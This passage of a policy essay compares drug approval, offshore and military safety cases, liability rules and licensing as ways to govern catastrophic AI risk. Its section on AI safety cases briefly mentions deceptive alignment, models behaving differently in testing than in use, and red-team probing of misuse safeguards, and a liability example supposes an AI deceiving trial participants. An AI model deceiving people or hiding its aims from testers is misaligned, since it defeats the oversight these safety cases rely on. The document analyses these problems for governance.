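The exact numbers depend on assumptions about side effects and how many drugs work, but the case for varying the threshold is persuasive. The FDA accepts the principle in its 2026 draft. It may allow a threshold above 2.5% for a grave disease without good treatments, although it gives no specific figure and still requires substantial evidence of effectiveness.

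### When the proof comes later

In 1992, partly in response to the AIDS protests, the FDA created accelerated approval. Under it, a company can rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that stands in for how patients feel or how long they live. A confirmatory trial follows to check whether the drug helps patients (BioSpace, *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*).

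Surrogates sometimes work very well. The FDA approved imatinib for a type of leukaemia in 2001 because it restored normal blood counts, and Prasad and Makary note that the later fall in deaths is visible in national cancer statistics. Relying on other surrogates has been disastrous. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors encainide or flecainide because these drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which often precede sudden death. In a later trial that counted deaths, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on placebo.

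A confirmatory trial is therefore essential, but the company has little reason to hurry, since it is already selling the drug and a bad result could end those sales. Patients may also hesitate to join a trial in which they might get a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug. The health department's inspector general reported in 2022 that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had incomplete confirmatory trials, and that 35 of these had missed their original completion date.

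The FDA gave Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, accelerated approval in 2011. Results from the confirmatory trial, reported in 2019, indicated that it did not work. FDA staff proposed withdrawing approval in 2020, but the drug's owner contested the proposal, and pregnant women continued to receive the drug until the agency withdrew approval in April 2023.

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and to withdraw a drug more quickly if the company neglects the trial. This restores some of the leverage the agency gives up when it lets sales begin. But these powers may not apply to many cancer drugs. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study of two decades of approvals for adult cancers. Most were regular approvals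 for expanded uses, which also relied on surrogates but without the conditions that come with accelerated approval.

### What the power to refuse changes in advance

The FDA has more influence than its number of refusals suggests, because companies plan their research around what the agency will accept. They abandon weak drugs long before applying, and design trials to answer the questions they expect reviewers to ask. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls this influence gatekeeping power.

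Suppose a company would earn $500 million from selling a drug that has a 10% chance of working. If it needed no permission, it could sell the drug untested. Now suppose it must first run a $100 million trial, which a working drug has an 80% chance of passing and an ineffective drug has the usual 2.5% chance of passing. Its expected income is 0.1 × 0.8 × $500 million plus 0.9 × 0.025 × $500 million, or about $51 million. That is less than the trial costs, so the company drops the drug, and the FDA never has to refuse it. If the drug had a 60% chance of working, the expected income would be $245 million, so the company would run the trial.

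The same example shows a danger in loosening the threshold. At 27.8%, the upper figure for pancreatic cancer, the trial would almost always detect a drug that works, but an ineffective one would often pass too. The weak drug's expected income rises to about $175 million, which gives the company a reason to test it. If every company tested drugs like that, about seven in ten of those that passed would be useless. A regulator who relaxes the standard for desperate patients therefore has to watch which drugs companies start testing.

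Because companies anticipate what reviewers will accept, even FDA's non-binding advice matters. FDA urges companies to discuss how they plan to prove effectiveness no later than the end of Phase 2. Companies may use a different approach if it satisfies the law, but one that ignores the advice may run a trial for years only to have reviewers reject it. Prasad and Makary likewise expected their article to produce a surge in drug development, though it changed no statute.

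Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies make more money from new products than from old ones, partly because patents expire. Even a very profitable company needs the FDA's goodwill for its next application, so it has a reason to report problems honestly and finish the studies it has promised. A company with only one drug and no plans for another has much less to lose once that drug is on sale.

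## Safety cases, where the operator argues and the regulator decides

A drug company mostly has to run the kinds of trial that the FDA expects, but the operator of a British oil platform chooses its own precautions. It assesses its own hazards, as it would under human-rights due diligence (HRDD), and writes a safety case arguing that its precautions are good enough. It may not operate until a regulator accepts the case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. The oil industry adopted it after a disaster.

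### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea took a safety valve off a pump for maintenance. The night shift did not know this and started the pump. The resulting leak caused an explosion, and the fire then burst pipelines from other platforms, releasing more gas that fed it. The disaster killed 165 of the 226 people on board and two rescuers, according to FABIG's *Piper Alpha*. Many of the dead had waited in the living quarters for an order to leave, but none was given.

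Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, and the energy secretary summarized its findings in Parliament (Hansard, 1990). Cullen thought senior managers at Occidental, the operator, had been too easily satisfied that the platform was safe. Government inspectors had visited regularly, and the authorities had prosecuted Occidental after a fatal accident in 1987 in which the same system of maintenance permits broke down. But the inspectors had not looked hard enough at how the company managed safety. An opposition MP told Parliament that only eight full-time field inspectors had covered 217 installations.

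Until then, the same rigid rules had applied to every installation (*Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea*, Oil & Gas Journal, 1991). Operators could comply with all of them and still have a hazard that the people who wrote them had not foreseen. Cullen wanted operators to find the hazards themselves and show the regulator how they controlled them. New rules would mostly set goals, though he expected some detailed ones to remain. He also recommended moving offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator.

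The government agreed, and from 30 November 1995 nobody could lawfully operate an installation without a safety case that HSE had accepted. According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), by March 1995 its assessors had raised 13 issues that operators had to resolve before acceptance and another 575 that might prevent acceptance. Operators responded with changes such as new equipment and better fire protection for escape routes.

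### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim, which the operator divides into smaller claims that it can support with evidence. Suppose an operator claims that everyone on its platform could survive a gas fire by sheltering in a refuge and then leaving by lifeboat. It might make three smaller claims:

- Everyone can reach the refuge within ten minutes. The evidence is a series of timed drills.
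- The refuge keeps out heat and smoke for two hours. The evidence is furnace tests on the walls and leak tests on the doors.
- Everyone can get from the refuge into the lifeboats and away within an hour. The evidence is launch trials.

In the argument, the operator explains why this evidence supports the claims and why the claims together are enough. Here, the refuge lasts 120 minutes, which is longer than the 70 minutes the evacuation takes.

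The regulator can accept all the test results and still reject the argument. The drills may have taken place in daylight, without smoke in the corridors. The furnace tests may have assumed a fire that burns only the platform's own gas, unlike the one on Piper Alpha. The fire might also destroy the lifeboats, making the crew's launch speed irrelevant.

### "As low as reasonably practicable"

An operator must show that it has reduced the risk from major accidents "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal explained "reasonably practicable" in 1949, in a case about a miner who died when part of an underground road collapsed. The mine's owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and could omit a precaution only if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending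 £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

HSE usually settles the question by comparing an operator's precautions with recognised good practice. If a new technology has no such practice, the operator has to compare costs and benefits more directly.

For example, suppose a blast wall would halve the yearly chance of an explosion that kills 50 workers, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Over 20 years it would save an average of 50 × 0.0005 × 20 = 0.5 lives. At the £1.65 million per life that HSE used in 2008, this is worth £825,000, so a wall costing £2 million would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But as a rule of thumb for risks to workers, HSE inspectors may expect a company to spend up to three times the benefit, or about £2.5 million. The operator would therefore have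 to build the wall. For risks to the public, the multiple ranges from two for low risks to ten for high ones. These multiples are only starting points, because neither HSE nor the courts have set a formula.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, reduced the test for chemical sites to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" Unlike HRDD, ALARP requires the operator to justify leaving out a precaution. But that justification still depends on the operator's own estimates. If it estimates the risk of an explosion at a tenth of the true figure, a blast wall will appear to be worth only a tenth as much.

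### How much risk is too much?

HSE also sets rough limits on the risk to any one person. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into three bands:

| Band | Yearly risk of death for one person | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk almost regardless of cost, or stop |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
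| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Maintain good practice; HSE does not usually ask for more |

HSE treats the numbers as guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, the rate of deaths at work in mining, quarrying and offshore oil and gas was about 1 in 14,600 workers, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. The ALARP test therefore matters more in practice than the upper limit.

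The bands can also make the risk of a catastrophe look acceptable. The earlier invented estimate was a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that an AI model enables an attack that kills a million people. Spread over about 8 billion people, that is a 1 in 80 million yearly risk of death for each person, well inside the broadly acceptable band.

HSE has a separate guideline for accidents that kill many people at once. It considers the risk of an accident that could kill 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if the estimated frequency is above once in 5,000 years. It derived this figure from the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. The withdrawn chemical-site guidance assumed that the tolerable frequency halves when the number of deaths doubles. If that rule were extended to an accident that kills a million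 people, the limit would be once in 100 million years, and the AI developer's risk would be 10,000 times too high.

HSE did not design the guideline for anything like AI, so the exact ratio means little. But a regulator that adopted only the bands for individual risk would allow the kind of risk it was meant to prevent.

ALARP has trouble with the largest risks too. Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite, so even a negligible chance of one would dominate a risk assessment. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem by letting a developer stop when the cost of further precautions would be grossly disproportionate. But no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm, so someone has to put a finite value on the catastrophe before the test can work.

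### Did the platforms become safer?

HSE's 1995 evaluation found some evidence that safety cases reduced risk. It looked at 13 installations whose safety cases estimated the risk before and after planned improvements. Expected deaths across all 13 fell from 4 a year to 1.19, or by about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for most of the reduction.

These were calculations that operators had supplied to get their cases accepted. HSE also warned that the regulations were probably not the only cause. Companies had started to modify their platforms straight after Piper Alpha, and a separate 1989 rule required them to fit emergency shutdown valves to pipelines. Some had acted early because they knew safety cases were coming, which makes a before-and-after comparison even harder.

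Researchers from Aberdeen University asked 21 companies what had led them to change how they managed safety. Nine credited the regulations at least in part, and ten of the others mainly credited Cullen's report. The researchers estimated that the safety-case rules had cost £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, about half of what the industry spent in response to the disaster. Of the 1,102 offshore workers who returned a questionnaire, 72% said the requirement made them more confident that someone was managing the risks.

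No accident on a British installation has since killed as many people as Piper Alpha. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the regulations work, because such disasters were always rare. If one happened every 30 years on average, the chance of none in the 33 years since the regulations took effect would be about one in three, even if nothing had improved. Around the 30th anniversary, HSE said that some operators had recently come "perilously close to disaster" and called for fewer gas leaks, according to The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*.

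The regulations probably did make platforms safer, since HSE's questions led to specific repairs. Nobody can say how much of the 70% they explain.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The danger came from decades-old design decisions, and the aircraft's recent safety case should have revealed it.

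Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave said that 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or poorly controlled when the "completed" document was handed over. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had played no part in writing it, and very few of them knew it existed.

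Haddon-Cave called this "paper safety", and it closely resembles cosmetic compliance with HRDD. He found the same habits in other military safety cases. Consultants wrote long documents, sometimes without ever having seen the equipment. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as deadly ones, and set out to show that the equipment was safe instead of asking how it might be unsafe.

The Nimrod safety case also lacked the offshore system's main protection, which is that an outside regulator must accept the case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote it with a Ministry of Defence team, and the ministry signed it off. The ministry had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but the review held QinetiQ partly responsible for the failure (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*).

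Outside scrutiny can be superficial too. After a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people in 1999, a former railway inspector told Cullen that auditors tended to focus on paperwork, checking whether a company was following its safety case but seldom asking whether the case was adequate.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases. He concluded that a competent one would have found the fire risk and prevented the crash (Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). He recommended shorter documents, written in-house with the people who use the equipment, and wanted to call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. Feakins and colleagues note that the ministry has reviewed and rejected risk cases as a method.

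### Safety cases for AI models

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made them a research topic in 2024. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three arguments that a developer might make: that the model cannot cause the harm (inability), that it could but safeguards prevent it (control), and that people can rely on the model not to do it (trustworthiness).

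Inability arguments rest on tests of dangerous capabilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes giving the model "proxy" tasks that stand in for parts of the real harm. If the model does badly, the developer treats this as evidence that the model lacks the capability. The conclusion fails if the tasks were a poor substitute or the testers did not get the model to perform at its best. Once a model does well, the developer has to rely on safeguards instead.

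Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show what that second kind of case could look like. Their imaginary developer has an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. It claims that, with safeguards, the expected harm stays below a set threshold, and supports the claim in four steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need.
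2. Testers try to get the assistant to fulfil them, and the developer records how long this takes.
3. The developer estimates how many novices would spend that much time, how likely they would be to succeed, and how much harm they would do with and without the assistant.
4. After release, testing continues. If the estimated risk rises towards the threshold, the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access, within a month in the example.

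The fourth step improves on the Nimrod case, which went unused. The third step is the weakest, because the developer can measure how long its testers need but has to ask experts how long a would-be killer would persevere. If the experts put the number of determined attackers ten times too low, the estimated harm will also be about ten times too low, however good the testing was.

The example also covers only novices with less than $30,000 who follow one route to harm. The developer has to argue separately that the assistant adds no danger in any other way, such as by helping a well-funded group or acting on its own. The developer must also assume that the model behaves the same in tests as in use. For catastrophic risk, those assumptions matter as much as the safeguards.

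Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate how much confidence such a case deserves. They took a small fragment of an inability case about cyberattacks, with seven parts that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If each part were 95% certain, confidence in the fragment would be only about 70%. A complete case would have many more parts. The calculation treats the parts as independent, and they say that several different arguments for the same claim might justify more confidence.

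Even 95% confidence in a safety case is low when the risk is a catastrophe. Suppose a developer argues that the yearly risk is 1 in a million, but there is a 5% chance that its argument is wrong and the risk is really 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 20,000, fifty times the figure in the safety case. Almost all of that risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, so looking for mistakes in it may be more useful than adding another test. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company do this.

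Feakins and colleagues have a more basic objection. They think AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" but mostly apply it to release decisions, arguing that a finished model is safe because nobody found a serious problem in testing. Aircraft engineers do test their engines, but they also argue from design decisions made years earlier. Feakins and colleagues therefore ask for evidence from training, release and later use in their own outline of an AI safety case. One branch covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another covers deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims.

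A safety case should start before the model exists, while the design is still easy to change. But AI developers know much less about how a change in training will affect a model's behavior than an engine designer knows about how a thicker blade will perform, so they will still have to rely heavily on tests.

Outsiders often cannot check those tests. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) sets out what a reader would need to evaluate each main type of safety claim, and which parts developers typically leave out. A regulator could demand the missing material before accepting a case. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests requiring a case even before training starts. In Clymer and colleagues' example, by contrast, the developer writes the case, and no regulator has to accept it before release.

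## When prior permission works better than a duty of care

A government that does not want to license a dangerous activity can instead allow it and make companies pay for the harm they cause. France's vigilance law works partly this way, since a company that neglects its diligence can owe damages. Ordinary accident law in the United States and Britain also makes people pay when they carelessly injure others. The prospect of paying should make a company careful without an official having to approve its plans.

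The economist Steven Shavell asked when that prospect is enough. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, an analysis that appeared in its final form in 1984, compares liability with safety rules that apply before any accident. The choice depends on four factors:

- **Knowledge.** Liability works better if the company understands the risk and the possible precautions better than officials do, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company.
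- **Ability to pay.** Liability works badly if the harm could exceed everything the company owns.
- **The chance of escaping a lawsuit.** Liability also works badly if victims may never find out who harmed them or may not sue.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts act only after someone is hurt, whereas a regulator has to check every company, including those that would never have had an accident.

Shavell thought that existing law broadly followed these factors. Courts deal with most everyday accidents, while regulators control major threats to health and the environment.

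For catastrophic AI risk, the first factor favours leaving judgment with the developer, which has the model, the test results and many of the people who can interpret them. A regulator that prescribed precautions would often choose the wrong ones. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) adds that rules spread established safety practices well but give companies little reason to invent better ones. A developer that expects to pay for any harm has a reason to invent them.

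Liability can also discourage a developer from using this advantage. Ramakrishnan (2026) warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a company may avoid investigating or disclosing a danger if the findings could help someone sue it. In Coglianese and Lazer's model of planning, firms similarly stopped looking for hazards that they would have to pay to fix.

Administrative cost matters less. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that the legal process costs at least a dollar for every dollar a victim receives. An agency would cost money even in years without accidents, but it would oversee so few frontier developers that its costs would be tiny compared with those of a catastrophe. The other two factors strongly favour control in advance.

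### The precaution a developer would skip

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey, sets out the problem of ability to pay. Let x be the amount a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. A company that has to pay for all the harm minimizes the same sum, so it chooses the level of care that is best for society. But if the company has only y to lose, and y is less than h, it minimizes x + p(x)y and usually spends too little on care.

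Suppose an AI developer could spend $2 billion on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The expected benefit to society is 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion, which is five times the cost. If the developer has only $1 trillion to lose, its own expected benefit is 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion, so it declines even if it has estimated the risk correctly. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $2 trillion to lose.

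This example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under the more common negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. Negligence can work better here, because a developer that takes the precaution escapes liability. If the chance of catastrophe without the precaution is 0.3%, a developer that skips it expects to lose $3 billion, so it would rather spend the $2 billion on the precaution. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is only $1 billion, and the developer still skips the precaution.

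Neither rule works if the catastrophe kills everyone, because nobody would be left to sue. Even a rich developer would therefore expect to pay no damages for causing extinction. A smaller disaster could have the same effect if it stopped the courts from functioning.

Even if the courts survive a disaster, the developer responsible might not have to pay for it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a victim has to connect the harm to a particular model and to something its developer did. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that AI was involved. Judges also sometimes limit a company's liability because the total would otherwise be enormous.

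Shavell proposes raising damages when those who cause harm often escape liability. If only a quarter of them pay, those who do should pay four times the harm. This would not help with a catastrophe, because the developer already could not pay damages equal to the harm.

A developer that has already caused a disaster may become more reckless. Ramakrishnan describes how a company that expects a ruinous judgment could "gamble for resurrection" by taking new risks that might earn enough to save it. If the $1 trillion developer thinks a pending case has an 80% chance of wiping it out, it has only $200 billion left to lose on average, so the $2 billion precaution is worth only $200 million to it.

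In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, doubts that the industry's main problem is inability to pay for accidents. Trout thinks the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and that competition for market share and overconfident founders may matter more. That is plausible for a $20 billion accident, but a $10 trillion one would bankrupt any developer. Racing its rivals would give a developer a further reason to skip precautions.

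### Insurance, near misses and taxes

One reply is to make developers buy insurance. The insurer would want to inspect the developer's safety work and charge more if it was poor. Trout favours a specialised insurer that covers only catastrophic risks, ideally one that the developers own jointly. The nuclear insurer's use of INPO's grades shows that insurance can reinforce other controls.

But insurers can't pay for the largest disasters either. Trout estimates that no company has more than $20 billion of this kind of cover, and that all American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of spare capital. If an insurer has promised at most $20 billion, a precaution that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves it only $20 million on average, so it would have no financial reason to insist on one that costs $2 billion. Trout accepts that nobody can commercially insure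 against extinction, but expects measures against smaller catastrophes to reduce that risk too, to the extent that the two are related.

American nuclear law leaves a similar gap, because the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for a radiation accident at the insurance available to it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the cap limits what victims can recover but not the harm itself. Reactors also need a licence, so the United States does not rely on insurance alone to make them safe.

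Weil would forbid developers to deploy a dangerous model unless they could find an insurer or set aside enough capital of their own. Weil admits this is partly regulation in advance. An insurer would control approval, and it would mainly care about losses up to its policy limit.

Weil also proposes charging developers for catastrophes that nearly happened. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The ordinary damages are $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. It therefore adds $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million for each victim.

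American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and they dislike punitive awards far larger than the ordinary damages. Here the punitive part is 200 times the ordinary damages. Legislators could change both rules, but the $2 billion would still be too little unless every such deployment led to a near miss and a successful lawsuit. If only 1 in 20 did, the developer would expect to pay $100 million for a $2 billion risk. Shavell's method of correcting for this would raise the award to $40 billion, which many companies could not pay.

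Weil acknowledges that the method works badly if catastrophes are unlikely to come with warnings. Developers might also learn to prevent the small failures that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges this danger and suggests basing punitive damages on how closely the small harm is correlated with the large risk. A court would have trouble measuring that correlation from a single accident.

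A tax on expected harm would avoid the problem of ability to pay. Shavell describes a factory with $100,000 that has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of damage. It could not pay for the damage, but it could pay a tax of $10,000. In the AI example, the precaution would save the developer $10 billion in tax, so it would spend the $2 billion. The tax would work even for extinction, because the developer pays beforehand. However, officials would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe to set the tax, which is no easier than deciding whether to grant a licence.

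### Using both

A government can regulate an activity in advance and still let victims sue. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, argue that doing both can make sense even if every company can pay for the harm it causes, because a company does not know how much care a court will demand.

If a company knows roughly what standard of care a court will apply, a little extra care greatly improves its chance of winning a lawsuit, so it may take more care than is worthwhile. With a new technology, the standard may be so uncertain that extra care hardly changes the company's chances, so it may take too little. A compulsory minimum would correct this. Because the fear of lawsuits already produces some care, Kolstad and colleagues would set the minimum lower than they would if it were the only control.

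A regulator should not apply that last conclusion to catastrophic AI risk. In an earlier version of the paper, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) make an exception for companies with no chance of facing a court judgment, where the safety standard should require the full level of care that is best for society. There is no chance of a judgment after extinction, and a judgment after a $10 trillion disaster would recover only a small part of the loss.

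Liability is still useful for the many smaller harms an AI model can cause. It can also strengthen a licensing system, because courts treat a breach of safety rules as powerful evidence of negligence. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, following the rules does not normally protect a company from being sued, so it may have reason to do more than the regulator requires.

### When to refuse

An authority that licensed AI models would risk the same two errors as a drug regulator, approving something harmful and refusing something harmless. But harm from an AI model could reach people who never used it, whereas a bad drug mainly harms the people who take it.

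In Shavell's survey, an activity is worthwhile if its benefits exceed the cost of care plus the expected harm. The same test gives a rule for refusing a licence. Let B be the benefit of approving the model, after the developer's costs, H the harm from a disaster, and p the probability that approval leads to one. Approval is worth B − pH on average, so the authority should refuse when p is greater than B/H.

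If a model would bring benefits of $100 billion and a disaster would cost $10 trillion, the threshold probability of disaster is $100 billion ÷ $10 trillion, or 1%. The authority should count only the benefits that society would lose by refusing. If a similar model is already on sale, or if the developer could fix the problem in a few months, those benefits might be only $10 billion, and the threshold would fall to 0.1%.

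The rule fails if nobody can estimate p, because the decision can then depend on how the authority averages conflicting guesses. Suppose one competent assessor puts the chance of disaster from the $100 billion model at 0.1%, and another puts it at 5%. Approval gains society $90 billion on average under the first estimate and loses it $400 billion under the second. The authority should refuse if it uses the ordinary average of the two estimates, 2.55%, but approve if it uses their geometric mean, about 0.7%, which some forecasters prefer when estimates differ by a large factor.

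Like the ALARP test, the rule fails if extinction counts as an infinite harm. The authority would have to refuse any model with the slightest chance of causing it, even if refusal also risked extinction.

The legal default matters most when nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. Licensing makes waiting the default, which is better if delay does little harm and a mistake would be permanent. But an authority that insisted on a reliable probability might never approve anything, so it would have to say in advance what other evidence it would accept.

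### Who should judge a risk to other people?

Some people would want to require outside permission even if the calculations didn't clearly favor it, because they think nobody should be the sole judge of risks they impose on others. This resembles the legal maxim that no one should be a judge in their own cause.

Taken literally, this principle would forbid too much. Kolstad and colleagues mention someone cutting down a garden tree that could fall on a neighbour's house. Requiring a permit for every tree would cost more than it was worth. The neighbours can reasonably accept the risk because money can repair the damage, they can sue for compensation, and they may want to cut down their own trees one day. People threatened by an AI catastrophe have none of these assurances.

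Developers can misjudge the risk of extinction even though their managers, who would die along with everyone else, have the best possible reason to be careful. The most optimistic developer can then decide for everyone. Suppose a certain kind of model is too dangerous to release, and each of five developers has a 10% chance of mistakenly thinking it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Trout includes this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, among the distortions in the AI industry. A single authority that covered all five developers and had the same error rate would make the mistake only 10% of the time.

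The principle has limits. Officials who refuse to permit a model also impose a loss on other people, such as patients who would have benefited from a discovery, and a national authority would be judging risks to foreigners who cannot vote in its country. The principle also doesn't require the outside judgment to come first, since a court that awards damages is an outside judge too. Permission has to come first only because nobody could repair the harm afterwards.

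### The case against licensing

In May 2023, witnesses at a US Senate hearing, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for AI regulation. Critics found this suspicious. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* argues that a new agency would tend to serve the companies it regulates, and that established developers would help design rules that raise their rivals' costs.

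Regulatory capture is a real danger, as the regulators of Boeing and Fukushima showed. In aviation, the NTSB partly remedies this by investigating accidents independently of the FAA. Keeping liability alongside a licence would also help. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, companies may find courts in many states harder to influence than one central agency, though rich companies could try.

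Licensing could also entrench the established companies, because a newcomer may be unable to afford an application as expensive as NuScale's. The best answer is to license only the most capable models, whose developers already spend billions. Compulsory insurance could also exclude companies with little capital. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download have a stronger complaint. They cannot recall a model after releasing it, so an authority that wanted to keep the power to recall models would have to refuse their applications. Ramakrishnan points out that refusing them could harm safety, because outside researchers can study open models.

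Officials could also use a licence to punish companies they dislike. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers this especially dangerous for a product that can create expressive content, and cites the US government's use of export controls in 2026, which led Anthropic to shut down its newest models for weeks. But the government did this without a licensing law. Cato opposes FDA-style approval for AI but argues that even a formal process under an act of Congress would be better, because the government would have to publish its reasons and companies could appeal. Such a law would reduce the danger but not remove it, since the NRC has a statute too and the White House still required approval of its regulatory changes.

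Delay is a more certain drawback. R Street notes that developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, so an assessment could be obsolete before anyone finished it. A licence could allow routine updates and require a new review only for a large increase in capability, but that review would still take time. If a model is worth $100 billion a year to society, a six-month delay costs $50 billion. If a disaster would cause $10 trillion of harm, the review must cut its probability by at least half a percentage point to be worthwhile. A review that cut it by 0.1 percentage points would prevent $10 billion of expected harm but cost $50 billion.

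The regulator's ignorance is the hardest problem to solve. R Street argues that no single agency could understand every use of AI, but an authority concerned only with catastrophes would not need to. Weil makes the better objection that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so a regulator cannot write rules that would ensure safety, short of banning models above some level of capability. Weil would rather leave the judgment to a jury, which would at least know how a particular system had failed.

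That is a good argument against telling developers exactly what to do, but a weaker one against licensing. The FDA can reject a drug without knowing how to design a better one, because the company has to supply the evidence. And a jury knows more because a failure has already happened, which doesn't help if the first serious failure is the catastrophe. But a licensing authority still has to recognise when a developer's evidence is bad. The FAA failed to do this with MCAS, and most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that would apply for licences.

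## Whether frontier AI can be licensed

The power to refuse a licence is useful only if the regulator knows what it is licensing and can tell a safe application from a dangerous one. Regulators of reactors, airliners, drugs and oil platforms could rely, to varying degrees, on five things:

- a product or activity that the law could define
- a standard of acceptable safety
- tests that predicted how the product would behave in use
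- a moment at which to stop the company before the danger began
- an authority able to judge the company's evidence

No regime fully met all five conditions. The FAA misjudged MCAS, and the NRC has never set a legal limit on the chance of a meltdown. Frontier AI has problems with all five, but some of these problems are easier to fix than others.

### Proposals for an AI licence

Markus Anderljung and colleagues made an early case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They worried that dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, that developers cannot reliably stop a released model from doing harm, and that models spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and enforcement that might include licences.

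Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, cite a more detailed scheme from 2024, which adapts the FAA's type certificate. It has four stages:

1. A company that plans to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power applies before it starts. It describes the model, estimates how capable it will be, and agrees safety and security measures with the regulator.
2. While the model trains under monitoring, the regulator lists the requirements for legal deployment. The company plans experiments to show that it meets each one.
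3. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator sets the conditions for deploying it and the precautions that the company must keep up afterwards.

Under this scheme, a company could not choose its tests after seeing which ones its model passed. But someone has to know which tests to list, and the scheme's own designer thought testing methods were not yet reliable enough.

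Carpenter and Ezell reached a similar view by comparing AI with drugs. They saw two main obstacles to licensing: enforcing rules on testing and development, and assessing catastrophic risk. Drug regulators work with large samples and well-defined risks, but AI evaluators had no established indicators of catastrophic risk. Carpenter and Ezell were describing conditions in 2024 and did not claim that licensing could never work.

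### What needs permission?

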